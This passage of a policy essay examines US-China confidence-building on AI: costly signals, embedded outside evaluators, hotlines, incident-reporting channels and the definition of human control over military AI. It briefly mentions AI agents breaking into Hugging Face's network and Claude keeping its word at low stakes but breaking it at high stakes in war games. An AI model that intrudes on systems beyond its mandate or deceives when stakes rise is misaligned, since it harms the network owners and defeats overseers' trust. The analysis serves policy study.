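The value of a mark depends on how easily a cheat can obtain or avoid it. Suppose that 90 percent of civilian data centres could get a certificate of civilian use. If 80 percent of disguised military projects could get one too, an analyst who began at even odds would be only 53 percent sure that a certified centre was civilian. If only 10 percent could, the analyst would be 90 percent sure. But somebody would have to look inside the data centres to keep that share down to 10 percent, which brings back the problem of exposure.

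The proposal looks more practical for weapons in the field than for training. A navy could examine a captured drone's hardware, or recognise a drone's signal, without knowing how the owner trained the software. Vaynman and Volpe rightly shift attention from AI as a whole to the weapons that contain it. But a state that wanted to surprise its rival would have a strong reason to leave the mark off.

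The cartel would also need both American and Chinese companies, but the promise of access to lucrative markets is a weaker incentive to join while the two governments are closing parts of their markets to each other. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that neither country will reach major milestones long before the other. A government that expected to pull far ahead would have less reason to accept limits. An armed group that had downloaded an open-weight model could ignore the cartel.

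China officially prefers a wider forum. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI. China could still join a smaller group, since it already belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports. But Beijing would probably see a club led by American companies as another attempt at containment.

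### Signals that only one kind of rival would send

Even with perfect inspection, B would learn only what A is doing now. To learn what A wants, B can look for a costly signal, an act that shows intention because a party with other intentions would have to give up too much to do it.

Suppose A can pause a large AI project, and B will trust A if it does. Being trusted is worth 5 to A whatever its intentions. If A seeks only security, it gives up 3 by pausing, so it gains 2 overall. If A is an aggressor whose plans depend on the project, it gives up 8, so it loses 3 overall. Only the security-seeker would pause, so B can safely conclude from a pause that A seeks only security. Now suppose both types would give up 3. Both would pause, and B would learn nothing, even though the security-seeker gives up as much as before.

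The pause can therefore separate the two types because an aggressor loses more by pausing, 8 rather than 3, but only if the value of B's trust lies between those two numbers. An aggressor that valued B's trust at 10, perhaps because a trusting B would be easier to surprise, would accept the loss of 8 and pause.

An aggressor might also announce a pause and carry on in secret. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats this as a problem of fakeability, meaning how easily an actor can send a signal without following through. Suppose pretending lowers the aggressor's payoff by 1, and B withdraws its trust if it finds out. If *d* is the chance of discovery, the expected gain from pretending is 5(1 − *d*) − 1, which is positive when *d* is below 80 percent. An announced pause that nobody can check is therefore weak evidence, even when a real one would be a large sacrifice.

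In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Kai Quek distinguishes four ways a signal can be costly. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied them to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test models before release |
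| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Large facilities for testing AI |
| Instalment costs | In the future, bit by bit | Continuing accounts of how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can win some back | Research on models that people can interpret more easily |

A promise ties a government's hands only if somebody can punish the government for breaking it. An elected leader may fear voters or the press, but a foreign observer can't easily judge how much. Instalment costs seem well suited to a long competition, because the rival can stop cooperating as soon as the government stops incurring them. Mueller similarly thinks rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well.

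CSET warns that the motives of AI companies may differ from those of their home governments, so a company's signal may reveal little about its government's motives. Imbrie and his co-authors discuss Anthropic, which had an early version of its chatbot Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back to avoid encouraging a race. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. The delay was also a poor signal in one respect, because most outsiders heard about it only after the race had begun. They also had to take Anthropic's word for the reason. Toner, one of the co-authors, was on OpenAI's board when they published this comparison, which was unfavorable to OpenAI.

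### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

A developer with dangerous habits or hidden capabilities has more to fear from permanent evaluators than a careful developer does, so the costs of admitting them could differ much as 3 and 8 do. But the difference depends on the terms of access. If evaluators can examine unreleased models, follow training as it happens and publish without permission, a careless developer would probably rather keep them out. If the company chooses the evaluators, decides what they see and edits their findings, the cost may be about 3 for either kind of developer.

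The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, yet they reached a different conclusion from the company about its agents' motives. Even restricted access can therefore produce findings that a company would not have published on its own. But a six-day visit after a famous incident is much easier to arrange than years of routine access, during which evaluators may come to depend on the company's goodwill.

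OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic makes the measure less burdensome for both, because neither has to bear the delay and the risk of leaks alone. It could also make the signal less informative. Once customers and regulators expect every developer to have evaluators, a careless company will want some too and will look for the mildest terms it can get. *Beneficence Signaling* lists changes like this, where incentives alter a signal's meaning over time, among the things a theory of such signals has to explain.

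Chinese officials would learn less from the evaluators than American regulators would. An evaluator at Anthropic can report whether the company follows its safety rules, but not what the Pentagon will do with the next model. Some in Beijing already see American calls for a slowdown as attempts to contain China. Mueller warns that foreign audiences can nearly always find something that fits their existing suspicions, and that a state with a threatening reputation may gain little from a single act of restraint.

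Evaluators with Chinese colleagues might be more persuasive, but they would also pass more information to China. CSET accepts that signalling creates tensions between transparency, privacy and security, and recommends rehearsing signals in exercises with allies and competitors. The exercises would at least show officials how the other side reads a signal before they rely on it in a crisis.

### Agreeing on what the words mean

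Shared definitions are an easier way to prevent some misreadings. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the United States and China to agree on what "meaningful human control" means. BOL News, a Pakistani outlet, reports the proposal as part of a dialogue between experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University.

Without a shared definition of human control, each government could keep its promise as it understands it and still appear to the other to be breaking it. Suppose government A thinks human control means that an officer approves an operation, and government B thinks it means that an officer approves every shot. A sends out drones under a commander's general orders, and one of them fires on a patrol boat without an officer approving the shot. A's officials believe they kept the agreement, but B's believe A violated it. B may trust A less than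 if the two had never signed anything.

### Time before the response

People can also interrupt the loop by holding back some responses. In the earlier example of automated cyber defence, each side answered 10 probes with 12, and the loop gain was 1.44. If officers on both sides stop one automated response in five, each side answers 10 probes with 9.6, the loop gain falls to about 0.92, and the exchange fades. If only A's officers do this, the gain is still 1.15. They would have to stop more than about 31 percent of A's responses for the exchange to fade without B's help.

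The loop gain hardly changes if the officers approve nearly everything on trust. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He adds that the Chinese military wants AI precisely to act faster than its opponents.

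According to BOL News, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes a narrower rule, under which only humans could start an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would add sectors such as energy, finance and health care. Such a rule would not affect most automated defence, but it would add a delay where a mistake would be most dangerous.

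Each side will still worry that the other will act while it waits, because no institution can halt two armed forces at once the way an exchange can halt all trading.

### The hotline and the ships

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. To save time, Khrushchev announced over Radio Moscow that he was withdrawing his missiles. The following year the two governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It carried typed text instead of speech, which gave officials time to translate a message and think about it.

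The hotline proved useful during the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. American aircraft took off from a carrier in the Mediterranean, and President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that they were going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war. The message reached Moscow before officials there had settled on an explanation for the flights, and they could compare Johnson's account with what the aircraft then did.

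Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria. A hotline can carry threats as easily as reassurances. That isn't necessarily a defect, because a government that misses a serious threat may blunder into a war.

According to the defence website War on the Rocks (2026), the two countries agreed in 1987 to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. On 31 October 2016, President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. American officials already suspected that the interference was deliberate, so the message served as a warning rather than a way to clear up a misunderstanding.

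The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with American and Soviet warships that harassed each other and sometimes collided. It required commanders to keep clear of the other side's ships, signal their manoeuvres, and refrain from mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at those ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents. Sean Lynn-Jones judged the agreement a success in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985). Dangerous encounters became less common, although the thaw in relations during the early 1970s may also have helped.

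The agreement had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Both crews could see a dangerous manoeuvre, so neither side had to open a secret facility to prove compliance. In AI, only one side may know that an incident has occurred, and the company responsible may be the last to find out. Naval officers also shared professional habits and wanted to avoid fatal accidents, and neither side had to give up any ships.

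Rules of conduct also do little when the dispute is real. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to sail there, not because either side had misread the other.

### Calls that nobody answered

China and the United States have had more trouble using their military channels. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone with authority in Beijing. The two defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China declined, and its defence ministry said the American action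 had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

An American officer can mistake an unanswered call in a crisis for hostility, but Chinese officers may need political approval before they speak, and Beijing may refuse contact to show its displeasure. American officials say their Chinese counterparts have also objected that reliable crisis communication would encourage American forces to operate closer to China. If China would ignore a call both in a harmless incident and before an attack, the caller can learn very little from the silence.

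Military contacts between the US and China had improved by late 2026. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November and three days of talks on maritime safety in Shanghai later that month. The two countries were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Progress was slow, partly because officials in the US administration disagreed with one another, so Beijing was not the only source of delay.

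### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement did not cover AI systems that might warn a leader of an attack or recommend a response, and neither government offered a way to check the other's compliance.

The two governments had held one round of talks on AI in Geneva that May. In September 2026 they discussed AI again as part of their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling this the first AI dialogue under that arrangement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it.

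Xi then visited Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which differ slightly. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text used "AI" and "in November 2026".

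President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, which nobody has built. An official who took the American text literally could conclude that the channel doesn't cover an ordinary AI agent breaking into a Chinese network. The negotiators presumably understand the broader meaning, but a duty officer reading the text in three years may not.

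In November the United States and China were still setting up the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, quotes Bessent as saying that it was meant to let either country promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Brazilian magazine Veja reported on 19 November, in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, that the details of the channel remained to be settled.

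Trump and Xi met again that day in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. But in the same interview, he first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". If A's drone fired on a patrol boat by itself, that would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

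VOA points out that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (in Czech) reports that China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

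It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as planned. On 24 November, an opinion article on the Chinese news site Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as scheduled for that month. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a meeting on 27 November. Trump and Xi had already discussed AI in Shenzhen on the 19th, so either government could claim that some exchange had happened in time.

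The Brookings and Tsinghua experts went further than the governments have. Besides the limits on cyberattacks, Jiang proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. Officials could use it to say that an unexpected operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that they were still investigating. The last option matters because OpenAI took about a week to identify its own agents as the intruders at Hugging Face. Officials who had to wait for a firm answer before calling might call too late. According to BOL News, neither government has formally adopted the experts' proposals.

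It is also unclear who would answer the phone. The finance and trade officials who run the AI dialogue are well placed to discuss a company's runaway agents. A drone that fires on a ship is a matter for the armed forces, who have their own channels. An AI attack on a power station could fall to either group, and a direct line would lose much of its value if officials spent the first hour deciding which one to use.

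### Do voluntary measures help?

War on the Rocks classifies the US-China dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals' actions easier to read. Nobody can enforce them. In 2023, a year into its full-scale war against Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures.

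Enforcement matters most when one side gains by cheating. In 1967 Johnson had no reason to hide the purpose of his aircraft, and the Soviet Union had no reason to want a war over a misunderstanding. When interests conflict, a broken rule can still provide a warning. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation of Russian troop movements near its border. Russia had promised to answer such requests, so its failure to reply was informative, but this warning did not stop the invasion.

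A channel can also give false reassurance. In 1962 Soviet officials used private contacts to assure Kennedy that they were not putting offensive missiles in Cuba, when in fact they were. A government could similarly use an AI incident channel to report an attack it had ordered as an accident.

The timing of a message can help B tell an accident from an attack. Suppose B thinks an intrusion into its networks is equally likely to be either. If A reports the intrusion before B has noticed it, that is strong evidence of an accident, because an attacker would be giving away its own operation. If innocent governments would do this 60 percent of the time and guilty ones 5 percent, B should become 92 percent sure that it was an accident. The same explanation is weaker evidence if A offers it only after B complains, because a guilty government loses little by denying an attack at that point. If 90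 percent of innocent governments and 80 percent of guilty ones would do so, B should be only 53 percent sure.

Early reports are also the hardest to obtain. American officials would have to admit a break-in that China might never have discovered, and a company might fear lawsuits if it told officials about one. Reports can also reveal secrets. If B asks A about an intrusion, A learns that B has detected it and, if A was responsible, which of its tools to replace. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on a short standard message that gives the time and the type of system affected but leaves out how the intrusion was found.

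Officials can also misuse a channel by closing it to protest about something else. War on the Rocks adds that negotiations over such measures can become an end in themselves, with diplomats celebrating another round of talks while the practical problem remains. Regular use is a partial remedy. Operators on the Moscow-Washington hotline exchanged test messages every hour, often passages from literature, so they knew the line worked and somebody was there.

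The AI channel could likewise begin with minor incidents, such as a company's agents straying into a foreign university's network. An official who has received ten accurate reports about small break-ins has some basis for judging the eleventh. But a government planning a serious deception could build such a record of accuracy on purpose, much as Claude kept its word at low stakes in Payne's war games and broke it when the stakes rose.
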